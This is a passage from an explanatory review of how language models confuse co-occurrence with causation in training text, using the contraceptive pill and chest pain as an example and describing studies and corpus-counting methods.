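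Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* that larger models can be more likely to complete a rare statement with the ending of a similar, more common one. They trained models on artificial text in which two sets of statements shared most of their words but had different endings, and one set was up to 100 times as common as the other. The rate at which models gave the common ending where the rare one was correct rose in proportion to the logarithm of each of three quantities: how much more common the first set was, how long the shared wording was relative to the words that told the sets apart, and how many parameters the model had. The researchers attribute the effect of model size to larger models compressing their training text more, which merges rare statements with common ones.

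Their result for length qualifies the earlier point about short prompts. A longer prompt helps only if the added words distinguish the case from others. For example, a woman might describe her pill and her chest pain at length but mention just once that the pill contains only a progestogen. A model that overlooks this detail will answer as it would for the combined pill, which is more common in text about clots.

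By contrast, *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) found that larger models trained for longer on the same amount of data made fewer false statements, but that adding data raised the rate of false statements. The two findings are compatible because a model can make fewer errors overall while a larger share of those errors follow the popular pattern. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) may explain part of how size helps. It attributes larger models' better prediction of rare words to more complex associations between words rather than to memorised passages. These associations could include the clues that distinguish a leaflet from a patient's question, but they could equally include more links with no causal basis.

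Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and three other existing models on short factual questions. They estimated the strength of a learned association by measuring how many Wikipedia articles mentioned both the things named in the question and those in the model's answer. The more articles they shared, the more confident the models were, and the more often they repeated the same answer over ten attempts. That confidence can be justified, since common pairings are often correct. But in two smaller models whose internals the researchers could examine, methods for detecting false answers also grew worse as the overlap increased. In the group with the most overlap, most of the methods did barely better than guessing. If the same is true of medical questions, a confident and consistent answer that links the pill to chest pain is poor evidence that the link is sound.

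## When a model states an association as a cause

A model can mention chest pain in a text about the contraceptive pill, predict that a woman taking the pill has a blood clot, or state that the pill caused her chest pain. An association learned from web pages where these terms appear together can lead to any of these outputs, but each needs different evidence to support it.

### Three kinds of output

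Causal statements have two rows in the table because a claim about pills in general needs different support from a claim about one patient.

| Output | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | A draft leaflet lists sudden chest pain as a reason to seek help | Medical advice on warning signs, and examples of how leaflets present it |
| Prediction | "About 3 in 100 women on the pill with this kind of pain have a clot" | Records of many similar women and their diagnoses |
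| Cause, in general | "Combined pills raise the risk of clots" | A comparison of users and non-users that deals with confounders |
| Cause, in one patient | "Your pill caused this pain" | A confirmed clot, and an estimate of how many such clots would have happened anyway |

A model can correctly predict one thing from another that didn't cause it. For example, some women take the contraceptive pill for acne, so a model could correctly predict a history of acne from the prescription, but it would be wrong to say that the pill caused the acne.

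The claim about one patient is the hardest to support. If a pill multiplies the rate of clots by R, and it causes the whole increase, then 1/R of the clots among users would have happened anyway and the pill caused the other (R − 1)/R. That share is 78% for combined pills, using the Danish ratio of 4.6, and 44% for progestogen-only pills, using 1.8. Once a scan has confirmed a clot, a combined pill is therefore probably the cause, while a progestogen-only pill is slightly less likely than not to be. The true shares could be higher, because the formula ignores clots that the pill merely brings forward. Before a scan the claim is far weaker, since the pill accounted for about 2% of the chest pains in the earlier calculation.

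### The dispute over causal knowledge from text

Researchers disagree about why models often answer causal questions correctly. Zečević and colleagues argued in 2023 that models are "causal parrots" that repeat causal statements from their training text. In the same year, Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-4 outperformed the leading statistical methods on several public sets of causal questions, although it had only the variables' names and the statistical methods had the data. On this second view, people have written so much about causes that a model can learn a great deal about them from text alone.

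Part of GPT-4's success certainly came from memorization. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* that when Kıcıman's team gave GPT-4 part of the table from one well-known test, it could fill in 61% of the rest. Another group found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on causal relations between events after January 2022 than on earlier ones.

Stating a cause from memory is not a defect in a model if the statement is true. A pharmacist who says that combined contraceptive pills raise the risk of clots is usually relying on memory too. For a well-studied drug, it matters a good deal whether the statements in the training text are mostly right.

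Feng and colleagues checked this by searching the public training text of two open models, OLMo 7B and BLOOM 7B, for phrases such as "X causes Y" and "Y is a result of X". True causal statements were on average 12 times as common as false ones. For example, OLMo's text contained "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times.

This supports the optimistic view, but the same researchers also found that the models were more accurate on relations that appeared more often in the text, as the parrot view predicts. On six causal diagrams, the correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.85 for OLMo and 0.40 for BLOOM. These correlations were calculated from averages over a few frequency ranges, so they don't show how much individual relations vary. Frequently stated relations may also be easier for other reasons.

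An experiment by Feng and colleagues avoids that second problem. They made up 100 causal relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted each one 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times into ordinary documents, and trained OLMo further on those documents. Accuracy rose with the number of insertions. They then kept 1,000 correct statements of each relation and added up to 1,000 that reversed or denied it. The more they added, the less often the model answered "yes" when asked about the correct relation.

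Denials in training text therefore have an effect, which supports the optimistic view. The word "not" made almost no difference to the models that Zhang, Li and Wu trained, but those models had read no denials about the invented cities. A model may need to read denials about a particular subject because it cannot reliably apply "not" to what it has learned. In that case, a model will learn that most chest pain in pill users has some other cause only if enough pages say so.

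Models can also adjust a causal answer to the circumstances. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o write short scenarios that made a known causal relation more or less plausible. For example, light rain in a city with good drains makes "rain causes flooding" less plausible. On one set of relations, GPT-4o answered "yes" 87% of the time without a scenario, 96% with a supporting one and 35% with a weakening one. Weaker models' answers also shifted in the expected direction, though some shifted much less. A model that only recited sentences would not do this. However, most of these relations are common sense, and a model can draw on a lot of text about the circumstances that affect them. Details that make a clot less likely, such as pain when someone presses a rib, are probably much rarer in text about the pill.

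Neither side has good evidence about medical trials. Feng and colleagues inserted bare statements of cause rather than reports of experiments, so we cannot infer from their results whether a model trained on a trial's findings learns the drug's causal effect or just another pairing of the drug with the outcome.

### Medical diagrams and the effect of wording

Before analysing data, epidemiologists often draw a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another stands for a direct effect. In *Can Large Language Models Build Causal Graphs?*, Long, Schuster and Piché (2023) tested whether GPT-3 could reproduce four such diagrams from the medical literature, on alcohol, cancer, diabetes and obesity. For every ordered pair of variables, they compared GPT-3's scores for two statements, one implying an arrow and one implying its absence. They counted GPT-3 as correct if the true statement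 scored higher.

They also tried adding a source to each statement, as in "According to medical doctors, ...". The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Diagram | No source | "Big Pharma" | "Medical doctors" | "Medical studies" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Cancer | 0.75 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Diabetes | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Obesity | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

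Using "increases the risk" instead of "causes" also improved the results on three of the four diagrams and made no difference on the fourth.

Long and colleagues called the results encouraging, because each diagram exceeded 50% with at least one wording. *Causal Inference with Large Language Model* (2024), a survey, likewise describes GPT-3's performance as good. That seems generous, because nobody would know in advance which wording to choose, and the one that gave a perfect score for cancer halved the score for diabetes. Fifty per cent is also easy to reach. These diagrams cannot have arrows in both directions between two variables, so a model that always denied the arrow would get at least half the answers right. The diagrams are also tiny. One with four variables has 12 possible arrows, so each answer is worth about 8 percentage points. GPT-3 is now very old, but a causal answer obtained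 with a single wording is probably still weak evidence of what a model has learned.

### Order of mention and order of events

Some features of a text can suggest a cause that the text doesn't state. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B further on statements such as "event5 happened before event3". The events were fictional and identified only by number, so the model could not have memorised anything about them beforehand. After this training, the model had to choose whether the first event in each pair causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither causes the other.

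In one version of the training text, sentences always named the earlier event first. The model then chose the earlier event as the cause in 92.59% of cases when the test sentence also named it first ("X causes Y"), but in only 1.85% when the test sentence named it second ("Y is caused by X"). When the training text always named the later event first, as in "Y followed X", the figures were 0% and 100%. The model had learned which event to name first, but almost nothing about which happened first. The 13 and 70 billion parameter versions behaved the same way.

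Varying the order in as few as 10% of the sentences greatly reduced this effect, but the models then tended to infer that an event caused whatever came after it (the post hoc fallacy). They made this error more often than the one in three expected by chance, and the larger models made it more often than the smaller ones. The models were better at ruling out causes. In 77% of cases, the 7B model correctly rejected the idea that a later event caused an earlier one, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

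The 7B model inferred the cause from statements of the form "if X had not happened, Y would not have happened" in only 29% of cases, slightly below chance, and larger models did no better. These statements should have been the most useful, since they come close to defining a cause.

Writers have some tendency to name a cause before its effect. Joshi and colleagues took 40 common causal relations, such as smoking and cancer, and searched the Pile for places where the two terms appeared close together. The cause came first 61% of the time, so a model that guessed the cause from the order would be right somewhat more often than not.

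Both cues would lead a model to blame the pill for chest pain. Warnings usually name the pill before the symptom, and a woman who reports chest pain will normally have started the pill first. But word order varies far more in web text than in the fictional statements, so the effect of naming order is likely to be much weaker after ordinary training. The post hoc fallacy is the greater worry because varied wording did not remove it. Adding explicit statements about which events did and did not cause others reduced it. The model then chose "no causal relation" more often, even for pairs that those statements did not cover.

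### Judging a medicine that does nothing

Psychologists use a simple test for a similar error in people, called an illusion of causality. They show volunteers a series of patients, tell them who took a medicine and who recovered, and ask how well the medicine works. Patients recover equally often with or without it, so the right answer is that it does not work, yet many volunteers judge it to be somewhat effective.

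Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave a written version of this test to GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They generated 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patient records and asked the models to rate effectiveness from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). In a second test, the models wrote news headlines for 1,000 abstracts about meaningless correlations, and the researchers counted the headlines that claimed or suggested a cause. In a third, the models read about 100 superstitions, each with two testimonies that undermined it, and rated how likely the bad or good luck was.

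| Measure | GPT-4o-Mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of the useless medicine | 75.2 | 43.5 | 33.8 |
| Ratings of exactly 0 | 0% | 12.1% | 28.5% |
| Causal headlines, writing as a journalist | 35.4% | 17.5% | 28.9% |
| Causal headlines, writing as a researcher | 30.1% | 12.9% | 30.9% |
| Mean rating for superstitions | 57.0 | 27.3 | 13.7 |

The headline figures are the easiest to interpret, since a headline in which one thing "drives" another is plainly a causal claim. In an earlier study, 22% of press releases written by people contained this kind of exaggeration, so the models were not clearly worse than people. Warnings in the abstract did not reliably prevent causal headlines. GPT-4o-Mini wrote slightly more of them for abstracts containing the statement "correlation does not imply causation" than for abstracts with causal language.

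The medicine ratings are weaker evidence. Carro and colleagues told the models to reply with a number and no explanation, so the models could not write out the counts and compare the two recovery rates. Some of the lists also concerned real treatments, such as paracetamol for fever, and it is reasonable to rate paracetamol above zero whatever a short list of records shows. The real treatments cannot explain GPT-4o-Mini's ratings, though, because it rated invented drugs about as high.

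The superstition test has a different flaw in that it confuses prediction with cause. The question was how likely the outcome is, given the supposed cause. Some people who break a mirror will have bad luck for ordinary reasons, so an answer above zero need not imply that the mirror was to blame. A test of a model on the pill could repeat this mistake if the tester asked how likely chest pain is in someone who takes it and treated a high answer as a causal claim.

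Models can also give familiar names more weight than data. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) describes models that attributed health effects to a drink's brand label, although the data they were given suggested otherwise. In another example, none of the models recognised that a pattern in real data was random variation.

### Working out causes from correlations

The tests above measure both knowledge and reasoning. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to isolate the reasoning with Corr2Cause, a set of 207,972 questions about variables called A, B, C and so on. Each question lists every correlation and independence among two to six variables and rules out hidden variables. The model must then judge whether a causal claim necessarily follows.

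For example, suppose that A correlates with B, B correlates with C, and A and C are independent. Only one diagram fits, in which A and C both cause B, so "A directly causes B" is valid. Now suppose that A and C are correlated but become independent once B is known. Three diagrams fit:

- A → B → C
- A ← B ← C
- A ← B → C

"A directly causes B" is true only in the first structure, so the claim is invalid. The toy corpus of health leaflets has the third structure. If A is a mention of the pill, B is the page type and C is a mention of chest pain, the two mentions are correlated, but they are independent once the page type is known.

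About 15% of the test questions have the answer "valid". Jin and colleagues tested 17 models and scored them by F1, which combines the share of a model's "valid" answers that are right with the share of valid claims it identifies. A perfect score is 100. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, later tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

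| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.4 |
| GPT-3 Curie, which always answered "valid" | 26.4 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 29.1 |
| BART MNLI, the best of the 17 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 64.6 |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts in stages | 79.8 |
| o3-mini, four prompts in stages | 83.8 |

GPT-4 in 2023 was thus hardly better than a model that gave the same answer every time. After further training on the questions, one model, RoBERTa-Large MNLI, scored 94.7, but it had at least partly learned the questions' wording. Its score fell to 55.5 when Jin and colleagues reworded the claims and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X.

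The reasoning models did much better without such training, although the results are not directly comparable. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar's prompts described the steps of a standard algorithm for deriving causal diagrams from independences, and the staged version led the model through them one at a time. The scores therefore partly measure how well a model follows a procedure. The instructions do not explain the whole gain, since a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 scored at most 48.6 with the same single prompt. There seem to be no published Corr2Cause results for models released in 2026.

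*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) is the closest recent test. Each task gives a model an invented story, a table of data and tools for running code. In one story, soil permeability is a confounder, like a woman's prior risk of clots. It affects both whether farmers irrigate and how fast the soil erodes, but nobody has measured it. In some tasks, the requested effect cannot be determined from the data, so the correct response is to decline to estimate it. In others, the model must work out what would have happened to particular cases under a different treatment, which is the kind of question raised by "did the pill cause this woman's pain?"

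On the tasks marked only as right or wrong, including those where the model should decline, GPT-6 Astra averaged 96% over three runs. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 81%, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 69%, a result affected by refusals from its provider's safety system. Each run had only about 34 such tasks, so small differences mean little, but the best current model can recognise when a causal conclusion is unwarranted.

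That weakens any general claim that language models cannot tell correlation from cause. It is less informative about how a model answers a patient who asks whether her pill is causing her chest pain. The stories in Leban and colleagues' exam set out which variables affect which, and the model has time and tools to analyse the data. The patient supplies no data or diagram, so the model has to draw the causal relations from its training text, and it may answer without lengthy reasoning.

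## Counting co-occurrence in training text

Anyone with access to a model's training text can count how often it mentions the contraceptive pill and chest pain together. The count can show how strongly the text links the two and what kind of writing the link comes from, but it doesn't measure medical risk or the model's behaviour. There seems to be no published count for this pair, so the procedure here is based on counts of other medical terms. The steps are to choose a corpus (a collection of text), list the terms, choose the unit of text, remove duplicates, count, compare the count with the number expected by chance, and read a sample of the passages.

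### Choosing a corpus

The best corpus is the text the model under study was trained on, if its developer has published it. Infini-gram, a search tool for open training text, covers the corpora of several OLMo 2 models, each with about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, according to its documentation, *API Endpoint*. It also covers older collections such as Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4.

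A corpus contains only text written before it was collected. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025), a study of medical language in training text, found no mention of COVID in C4, because its pages are older than the pandemic. A corpus that ends before 2025 likewise cannot include the Danish clot rates from that year.

Two corpora built from the same web crawl could also give different counts if they were filtered differently. Jia and colleagues cite earlier research showing that C4's filters removed some kinds of page, including some about health, more than others. A filter for sexual words, for example, might remove pages about contraception.

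### Listing the terms

Writers refer to the pill as "oral contraceptive", "birth control pill", "COC" or a brand name such as Yasmin or Microgynon. Counting only one of these terms would miss most pages about the pill, so the count needs a list of search terms. The list should separate combined from progestogen-only pills, since their risks differ, and have a third group for pages that don't specify the type. For chest pain, the list should include "pain in the chest", "tight chest" and the doctors' abbreviation "CP".

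Short terms can match irrelevant pages. "The pill" can be any tablet, Yasmin is a common first name, and "CP" also stands for cerebral palsy. Jia and colleagues corrected for this when they counted how often medical abbreviations appeared with their full forms, since an abbreviation like "CA" can mean cancer or California. They sampled up to 500 matching documents, asked GPT-4o which ones used the abbreviation in its medical sense, and multiplied the total count by the fraction that did. With invented figures, if 300,000 pages contained both "the pill" and "chest pain", and "the pill" meant the contraceptive in 150 of 500 sampled pages, the corrected count would be 90,000.

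Jia and colleagues asked several models to expand abbreviations in snippets from clinical notes. Accuracy correlated more strongly with the corrected count (0.56 to 0.72 across the models) than with the raw count (0.44 to 0.66).

### Page, window or sentence

Counting the pages that contain both terms is easiest, but it picks up many accidental pairs. If a health site's menu links to "Contraception" and "Chest pain", every page on the site contains both terms, even a page about hay fever. Jia and colleagues found that the two terms they searched for very often appeared on the same page without having anything to do with each other.

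Counting two terms only when they share a sentence removes most of these pairs, but it also misses warnings in many leaflets. A leaflet may say "Stop taking the pill and get help at once if you have any of these:" and then list symptoms. A program that splits the text at line breaks will treat a list item such as "sudden chest pain" as a separate sentence that does not mention the pill.

A reasonable compromise is to count co-occurrences within a window, a fixed number of words on either side of a term. A window of 100 words would usually include both the introduction and the list. It would still miss a leaflet that names the pill once at the top and calls it "this medicine" afterwards, and it would count some menu items as co-occurring because they are close together. Removing menus before counting and trying several window sizes both help.

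Published studies have used a wide range of window sizes to count co-occurrence. Jia and colleagues required the terms to be within 200 characters of each other. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) counted diseases and demographic groups in windows of 50, 100 and 250 tokens, and the size did not change which group ranked first. A companion study, *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024), found consistent results with windows of 20 to 500 words but some variation with whole documents. These results are for demographic words, and pairs whose co-occurrence depends on lists and menus may be more sensitive to how much text is counted together.

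### Removing duplicates

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an analysis of ten training corpora, found that about half of the documents in RedPajama were duplicates. A raw count includes the warning in a pill leaflet once for every copy of the leaflet.

Exact copies are easy to find, but copies with a different header or date need an approximate method. In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) used one such method, MinHash, on HC4, a corpus of medical literature. MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity of two documents, which is the number of short word sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either.

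The program splits each document into overlapping sequences of five words, uses a hash function to turn each sequence into a number, and keeps only the smallest number. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of matches across 256 hash functions is a good estimate of that similarity. To save time, the program compares only documents that agree on a whole group of these numbers.

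Maslenkova and colleagues set the threshold for a duplicate at a similarity of 0.85. If two leaflets have 1,000 distinct sequences each and share 920 of them, their similarity is 920 / 1,080, or about 0.852, so the program would remove one, even if the leaflets were for different brands. The method removed only 1.85% of the documents in HC4, which had already been checked for matching identifiers, but it removed 16% of the articles from Nature's open-access journals.

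It is best to report the count both with and without duplicates. The count without duplicates better reflects how many writers independently connected the pill with chest pain. But a model learns from every copy left in its training text, so the raw count is closer to what it was trained on.

### Counting and comparing with chance

The analyst needs four counts, all in the same unit: passages that mention the pill, passages that mention chest pain, passages that mention both, and all passages. From these they can calculate the PMI described earlier, preferably for each type of page separately, because pooling leaflets with other pages creates a link by itself. Some search tools count occurrences in the text instead of pages. In Infini-News, which searches news articles, one article can contribute several occurrences, so dividing its count by a number of pages would give a meaningless ratio.

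Comparison pairs make the result easier to interpret. An analyst could calculate the PMI of the pill with earache, which the pill is not known to cause, and of ibuprofen with chest pain. If the pill were linked to earache almost as strongly as to chest pain, most of its link to chest pain would probably exist because health pages mention many drugs and symptoms.

### Reading a sample

None of these counts distinguishes "can cause" from "does not cause", so someone has to read a random sample of the passages and classify them. The table gives a small coding scheme, with invented examples and invented results for a sample of 100 passages.

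| Code | Example | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | "The pill gave me a clot, and that was the chest pain." | 12 |
| Warning | "Get help at once if you have sudden chest pain while on the pill." | 46 |
| Denial | "The pill had nothing to do with her chest pain." | 5 |
| Treatment | "She had chest pain with every period until she went on the pill." | 2 |
| Unrelated | "Related articles: Choosing a pill. When to worry about chest pain." | 35 |

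The treatment example is rare but medically possible, because endometriosis in the chest can cause pain during periods and doctors sometimes treat it with hormones. For acne, treatment would probably be among the most common codes.

Some passages fit two codes, such as a leaflet that says the pill can cause clots and then tells readers to seek help for chest pain. One workable rule is to code any statement that the pill causes clots or pain as a causal claim, and to use "warning" only for passages that give advice without stating a cause. The reader should also record the type of pill, any rate given and the kind of website. Two people should code the same passages independently and compare their results, since frequent disagreement would mean the rules are unclear.

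Jia and colleagues used a formula to extend such a sample to the whole corpus. Suppose 80,000 pages mention both terms, the terms are close together in a quarter of the pages examined, and 12% of 100 sampled passages make a causal claim. The estimated number of pages with a causal claim is then 0.12 × 0.25 × 80,000 = 2,400. With only 100 passages, the 95% interval for the 12% runs from about 7% to 20%, so the true number could be between 1,400 and 4,000 pages.

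A separate code for warnings makes a large difference. Jia and colleagues used only three codes, "support", "against" and "unknown", and measured support as a share of the passages that took a side. With these codes, support in the invented sample for the claim that the pill causes chest pain would be 58 out of 63 (92%) if warnings counted as support, and 12 out of 17 (71%) if they counted as unknown. Three codes are adequate for a false claim, such as that vaccines contain microchips, but the pill's link with chest pain is partly true, and most of the text about it may be warnings.

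### Search tools for open corpora

Reading trillions of words for each query would take far too long, so search tools build an index in advance. infini-gram uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that begin there. All occurrences of "chest pain" are therefore next to one another in the list, and the program can count them by finding only the first and the last.

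Of the tools described here, infini-gram suits this task best because a query can combine terms with AND and OR, so one query can count places where any name for the pill appears near any name for chest pain. By default, the terms can be up to 100 tokens apart, and the user can extend this to 1,000. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, the program estimates the count from a random subset of 50,000 documents. According to the documentation, this can produce a count of zero even for simple words such as "birds" and "oil". The pill and chest pain are both common enough for this to be a concern. Users can raise the limit to 500,000, and the output shows whether a count is approximate.

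A suffix array takes up several times as much space as the text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a compressed index, called an FM-index, that is 44% of the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes of text on a single machine in 50 days, including three months of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They estimated that 75 such machines could have done it in 19 hours. Counting a short phrase takes less than half a second.

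According to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, the index now extends to the July 2025 crawl. But each query can contain only one phrase, so an analyst would have to retrieve the text around each mention of the pill and then search that text for chest pain. Queries are also case-sensitive, so a search for "chest pain" would miss list items that begin "Chest pain", which are common in leaflets.

Both tools find only exact wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that also finds similar phrases, including those with an added, missing or replaced word. The search represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and words with similar uses have similar vectors. To stay fast, it builds up each phrase word by word and drops any beginning that never occurs in the corpus. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of these searches took less than 0.28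 seconds.

Searching by similarity is useful for finding wordings that nobody thought to list. It is less suitable for the count itself, because words used in similar ways can have different meanings. Yoneda and colleagues' measure gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical. A search for "chest pain" might therefore return "back pain".

### Diseases and demographic groups

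*Cross-Care* is one of the most thorough comparisons of medical co-occurrence with what models predict. Chen and colleagues counted how often 89 diseases appeared near words for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups in a deduplicated version of the Pile. Two doctors compiled the lists of disease names and synonyms from standard medical vocabularies. The team tried software that could distinguish "white" as a race from "white" in "white blood cells", but it was too slow for the corpus, so the counts include some uses of words like "white" that don't refer to race.

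They then tested two families of models, Pythia and Mamba, trained only on the Pile. They put each disease and group into ten sentence templates, such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America". To rank the groups for each disease, they averaged the model's logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of groups that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and a value near 0 means there is little or no relation. Only 15 of the 89 diseases had comparable US figures on how common the disease was in each group.

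The Pile mentioned White people most often for 87 of the 89 diseases, and men more often than women for 59. The models' rankings partly matched these counts. Pacific Islanders came last in both, and the models' gender rankings were usually closer to the Pile's counts than to real prevalence. But agreement on which racial group came first was generally poor. The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease, while in the counts Indigenous people were second from last for 86 of the 89. Larger models matched the gender counts less closely than smaller models did, and agreement was no better for diseases that the Pile mentioned often.

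Agreement with real prevalence was close to zero at every model size. Chen and colleagues also tested models with other training data, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and none scored above 0.33, with a median of −0.05. The models' answers depended on the language of the question. The Llama and Mistral models favoured women when asked in Chinese and men when asked in French, although the question was always about patients in America.

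The figures for diabetes show how such results arise. The Llama 3 ranks are for the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Group | Mentions with diabetes in the Pile | Rate per 10,000 people | Rank in Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 129,358 | 860 | 2 |
| Black | 73,293 | 1,310 | 3 |
| Asian | 28,723 | 1,140 | 1 |
| Hispanic | 24,370 | 1,320 | 5 |
| Indigenous | 13,062 | 2,350 | 4 |

The ranking by mentions is almost the reverse of the ranking by rate, with a tau of −0.8. But a large group will have more mentions than a small one even if each member is less likely to have the disease. Multiplying the rates by the US population shares that Hansen and colleagues give yields about 497 White, 247 Hispanic, 158 Black, 67 Asian and 16 Indigenous people with diabetes in every 10,000 Americans. The tau between the ranking by mentions and this ranking by number of patients is +0.6. The template is also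 about who the patients usually are, which depends on the number of patients, not the rate. Part of the mismatch between the Pile and reality therefore comes from comparing raw counts with rates.

Even so, Llama 3's ranking has a tau of 0 with the number of patients. For all 15 diseases, the model ranked Asian people first, Hispanic people last and women ahead of men. A ranking that does not change with the disease probably reflects how well each word fits the template more than anything the model has learned about the disease. In a similar test for the pill, the score for "chest pain" after "women on the pill often have" would mean little without scores for other symptoms and drugs.

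### The companion count

Hansen and colleagues counted mentions of 18 diseases in the RedPajama training dataset. Within a 100-word window, 43% of these mentions appeared with a word for gender and 8% with a word for race. Gender words accompanied 64% of disease mentions in books but under 5% in scientific papers from arXiv.

Of the racial mentions, 46% were of Black people, who make up 12% of the US population, and 38% were of White people, who make up 58%. *Cross-Care* found that White people were mentioned most often for nearly every disease. The two studies used different corpora, diseases and word lists, and neither separated "black" the race from "black" the colour. Hansen and colleagues suggest that their result may partly reflect this ambiguity and writers' tendency to mention race mainly when a person is not White. Because such counts can disagree about which group is mentioned most,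 it is worth reading a sample of the mentions before relying on the totals.

Hansen and colleagues also compared the counts with patient descriptions that GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. For hypertension, Black people were slightly overrepresented in the text and much more so in GPT-4's descriptions. For tuberculosis, Hispanic people were underrepresented in the text but overrepresented in the descriptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore call their evidence mixed on whether frequency in the training data is the main influence on a model's output. They also note that an association can arise indirectly, through a concept they did not count, such as poverty.

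### Disputed medical claims

In the second part of their study, Jia and colleagues sorted passages by whether they supported or rejected a claim. They chose 12 pairs of terms that represent disputed or debunked claims, such as vaccines and autism. For each pair, they used GPT-4o to read up to 100 documents in which the terms appeared close together. The table gives some of the results for Dolma, the training corpus of the OLMo model they tested. The share is calculated only from passages that supported or rejected the claim.

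| Pair | Share supporting the claim | Estimated supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy and arthritis | 66% | 330 |
| Fluoride and cancer | 61% | 5,000 |
| Vaccines and autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| Ivermectin and COVID | 30% | 27,000 |
| Vaccines and microchips | 4% | 330 |

Jia and colleagues also tested four general models on the claims. When they asked directly whether there was evidence for a claim, 85% of answers denied it and 10% supported it. When the question assumed that the claim was true, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?", 54% of answers denied it and 31% supported it.

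For OLMo and another model, Alpaca, support for a claim was more closely related to the share of documents that supported it than to the number that did. None of the three models with public training text denied the claims about magnets and fluoride, which had the highest shares. This fits the earlier finding that denials in training text affect a model's causal answers. For the pill, this suggests that the balance between causal claims and denials may matter more than the number of shared pages.

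The evidence is limited because there were only 12 claims and one person classified the answers. Obscure claims may have a high share because few people bother to refute them, and models may know less about obscure topics for other reasons. GPT-4o agreed with human readers on 98% of 50 examples when marking answers about abbreviations, but judging whether a passage supports a medical claim is harder.

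Many passages took no side. These were mostly low-quality pages, such as long lists of terms, and many were near-copies of one another. The supporting documents came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. Some passages also rejected true claims. Of the passages in Dolma that took a side on whether the measles vaccine is safe and effective, 17% rejected the claim, mostly based on personal stories.

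Jia and colleagues also found that the frequency of a term in web text is a poor predictor of how often doctors use it. The abbreviation "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) occurred 10,766 times in a collection of hospital discharge notes but in only about 12 relevant documents in Dolma. Across 100 such terms, the correlation between the two sources was 0.15. A count of web pages is therefore weak evidence of how often the pill and chest pain appear together in medical records.

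### Models with different training text

Unlike the studies above, which compare counts with existing models, Maslenkova and colleagues trained new models on different corpora. They used three model designs, based on GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral, and trained each design separately on HC4 and on two general web collections, SlimPajama and FineWeb. Each of the nine models was trained on 89 billion tokens.

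The researchers took exam questions about patients in pain and made versions that differed only in the patient's ethnicity, gender or age, plus a version that omitted that detail. They then measured how likely each model was to name various painkillers. A group's score was the number of drugs the model was significantly more likely to name for that group, minus the number it was significantly less likely to name.

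Training on HC4, a corpus of scientific papers and clinical guidelines, clearly changed the associations but did not remove them. For Asian patients, models trained on HC4 tended to favour painkillers, while models trained on web text tended to name opioids less often than in the neutral version. For elderly patients, the HC4 models tended to name opioids less often, while the models trained on web text tended to favour painkillers.

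The model's design also mattered. Most of the models named opioids more readily for women, but the GPT-2 models trained on HC4 and FineWeb named them less readily. Other designs were trained on the same text, so counting co-occurrences in it could not predict the difference. These models had at most 179 million parameters, and Maslenkova and colleagues expect some of the effects to shrink in larger ones.

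### Closed corpora and later training

Developers of most leading commercial models keep their training text secret. An analyst can instead count co-occurrences in Common Crawl, since developers commonly draw on similar web text, but each developer filters it differently, adds other sources and may repeat some of them. A count from an open corpus is therefore a guess about how often the terms appear together in a model's training text.

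Counts of the original training text also don't reflect any training that developers do afterwards. In *Cross-Care*, Chen and colleagues found that every later training method they examined for the largest Llama 2 model made it link diseases more often to women and less often to Black people in English, and none brought it closer to real prevalence. Jia and colleagues found that models with extra medical training supported disputed claims in 17% of answers to direct questions, compared with 10% for the general models. A developer might also train a model to recommend urgent care for any chest pain, which would change its answers about the pill but not the counts.

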